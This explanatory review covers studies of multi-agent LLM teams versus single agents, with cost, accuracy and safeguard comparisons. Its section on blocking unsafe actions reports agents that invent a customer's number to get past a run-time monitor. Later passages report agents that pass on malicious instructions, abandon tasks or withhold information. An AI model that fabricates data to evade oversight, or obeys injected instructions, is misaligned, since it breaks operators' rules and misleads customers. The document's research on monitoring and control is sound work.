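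According to the study's best-known figures, independent teams multiply errors by 17.2 and centralized teams by 4.4. These numbers are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as many tasks.

| Design | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error growth in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
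| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, errors grew by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the averages in the table, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and a single agent failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, while centralized teams failed about as often as a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the designs, error growth in the traces didn't predict performance by itself.

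They also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. In 15 of 16 cases, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent. However, each case had only 20 tasks, and the effect behind the rule is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for the small number of benchmarks.

A simple model shows why discussion might help weak agents and hurt strong ones. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, each round of discussion corrects a share a of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. If a share p of the agents are right at the start, one round changes that share by

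(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative when p is greater than a/(a + b). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75%. A team whose agents are right 60% of the time improves to 66%, while one whose agents are right 90% of the time falls to 84%. The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many agents are right, which may not hold in practice.

Small models may have an advantage in systems of many models. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total agreement and corrected few errors, while small models remained more independent. That independence is useful only if the small models are right often enough.

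### Teams with the same budget as a single model

A team makes more calls to a model than a single agent does, so some of its apparent advantage may come from the extra attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results from an earlier study, averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among five separate attempts, with no debate, was more accurate than either, at 74.7%.

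The debate also costs much more than the vote. With K agents and T rounds, in which each agent reads the others' latest answers, a debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. For five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question, that is 10 + 20 × ½, or 20 attempts.

His audit covers nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single attempt by one model, but in 53 of these the team had no advantage once the single model could make several attempts. On average, the teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single model given repeated attempts or a matched budget.

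Discussion among agents can add information only if they hold different evidence, although it may also help them use evidence they all share. Suppose each of three agents sees one random bit and the question is whether the sum of the bits is odd. Any two of them can only guess the answer, but all three together can work it out. Agents still have to share and combine their evidence correctly, and in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with divided evidence, the debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four options.

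Other work also favors single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that a single agent matched or beat teams when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on eight power systems. The team's plans cost the same as the single agent's for five systems and slightly more for the other three.

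*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) is the most direct test of the 45% rule. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and simulated about 7,950 customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Their team was three copies of one model: a coordinator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and a policy adviser that answered questions about the rules. Over the 12 combinations of model and company in the main analysis, the team's task completion rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than a single agent's (95% interval 12 to 44 points).

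In two of the combinations, the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict that the team would do better, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without the budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the usual number of tokens. These results are evidence against this particular team more than against teams in general, because the coordinator never saw the descriptions of the tools it was planning to use, and Yang and Shi didn't rerun the full experiment with that fault fixed. With a different simulated customer, the team gained 10 points in one combination.

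### Teams that include smaller models

Kim and colleagues tested something close to the proposal that a large model should do an agent's planning and small models its routine jobs. They mixed strong and weak models on the web-search task. Mixed centralized teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. With each of the three companies' models, teams with strong workers also did better than teams with a strong coordinator. These results count against the proposal, but the weak workers were general models with no extra training for their jobs, so fine-tuned specialists might do better.

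Smaller models can also fail to hand off work in the required format. *MASLab* (2025) examined a team that starts by listing the agents it needs in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, format errors caused 53% of the team's failures on one benchmark and 57% on another. Fine-tuning on examples of the exact format might prevent many of these errors.

Cost comparisons can mislead when the tasks differ. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs in which each agent covered one industrial domain. But the single-agent runs included the benchmark's most demanding type of task, so this difference doesn't show that dividing the work saved money.

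None of these experiments trained small models for separate jobs, chained them together, and compared the chain with one general model on reliability, cost and how easily people could trace faults. A company choosing between the two would need that comparison.

### Blocking unsafe actions

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe plans for agents. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature method. A run-time monitor checks each action just before the agent carries it out, so it works even when the agent makes up its plan as it goes. But it can't check steps the agent hasn't planned yet, and its guarantees cover only one step or a few.

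Stopping unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the task safely. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking. The rules require the agent to confirm the customer's identity first, but it skips that step, and the monitor blocks the cancellation. The agent then invents the customer's number instead of asking for it, and tries again. If the monitor accepts the invented number, the agent completes the task but breaks the rules. If the monitor keeps blocking the agent, the booking is never canceled.

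Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, observed this behavior in simulated airline and retail conversations. Their monitor intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. (The paper also describes the 94% as a share of conversations, which would be a weaker result.) After a block, the agents completed at most 21% of tasks. The extra planning and checking doubled or nearly tripled the number of tokens, depending on the setting.

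Two features of the experiment make the result less general. If the monitor rejected three proposals in a row, the software let the third through so that the conversation could continue. In addition, the planner, actor and monitor were all the same small model, with either 9 or 20 billion parameters. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the finding "very low" because it comes from a single study in one narrow setting. They give the same rating to seven of the nine main claims in their review.

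Newer models do better on related tests but still make many mistakes. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested whether agents gather the required evidence before taking a consequential action. The best configuration, Claude-5 running in Claude Code, got everything right in 67.2% of cases. It scored 97.7% when graded only on its final decision, but between 60% and 66% when the grade also covered the steps required to reach and carry out that decision. An operator who looked only at decisions would miss most of these failures.

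Verifying a team is harder than verifying one agent because the number of joint states multiplies with each added agent. Five agents with 100 possible states each have 100⁵, or 10 billion, joint states. The two studies of multi-agent systems in the review avoid this problem by treating the team as a single process. Language-model agents usually can't see one another's internal states. If such agents also remember everything that has happened, no algorithm can determine in every case what a group of them could bring about by acting together.

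Faults can also arise between agents, so *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checks at the handoffs must inform someone who can act on problems across the whole system. People can combine individually safe models to do harm that none of them would do alone. Malicious instructions can also pass between agents, and *LumiMAS* (2025) links such instructions to agents that abandon their task or withhold information.

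### Tracing a failure to its cause

Failures in commercial use are less well documented than failures in experiments. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalog of 63 incidents with language-model agents, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. The catalog covers agents in general, so it doesn't show how often teams of agents fail or whether investigators can identify the agent responsible.

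Yang and Shi's study shows why an investigation needs detailed records, since the final scores alone would have shown only that the team did badly. Their software recorded every order the coordinator gave to change a record, along with the change the database agent then made. Comparing the two showed that the database agent had departed from about three quarters of the orders. The coordinator had written those orders without seeing the tool descriptions, which probably explains many of the mismatches.

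Investigators often have to work out from a trace which agent made the decisive mistake, and they may disagree. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a system called AEGIS inserts errors of known types into traces so that researchers can test whether a method for finding such mistakes identifies them correctly. These planted errors may be easier to find than the misunderstandings that arise naturally between agents.

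### Safeguards with measured benefits

A typed interface, which fixes the form of each message or action, can prevent some errors. The strongest result in Dantas and colleagues' review comes from Agent-C, a system that uses a logic solver while the model is writing an action, so the model can produce only actions that follow the rules. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Unlike the monitor in *The Verifier Tax*, Agent-C finds a permitted action to replace the forbidden one, so the agent can continue.

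But a correctly formatted message can still have the wrong meaning. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of its translations followed the language's syntax, but only 24.8% described the right problem. An interface that checks only syntax would have accepted nearly all of them.

Developers can also check a workflow before using it if they fix its steps in advance. A tool called AgentProof examined 18 workflows and found that 55% failed a requirement for human approval. It can check a workflow with up to 5,000 steps in less than a second, but it can't analyze plans that agents make up once they are running.

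Evidence on limiting permissions is mixed. In Yang and Shi's team of agents, only the database agent could change records, but the team did not make measurably fewer wrongful changes than a single agent. The database agent could not refuse an order, so the restriction limited which agent could make changes but not what changes it could make. Rules about the actions themselves have worked better. AgentSpec, a monitor that applies such rules, prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by programming agents and all hazardous actions in tests with robots and other embodied agents.

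A monitor can also warn people instead of blocking the agent. ProbGuard estimates from past behavior whether an agent is heading toward a violation. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behavior by about 65%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. This approach needs records of earlier runs on similar tasks, and someone has to be available to respond to the warnings.

Having other agents check the work helped in some experiments. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams with a coordinator or discussion made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, although they completed about the same share of tasks. Yang and Shi cite another study in which a verifier that checked an airline agent's actions against the conversation raised the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. Agent-C's solver, which works differently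 from the model it checks, had a better result than the monitor in *The Verifier Tax*, which was another copy of the model it checked. This fits the view that a different kind of checker is more useful, but the two experiments also differed in their models and in what happened after a violation.
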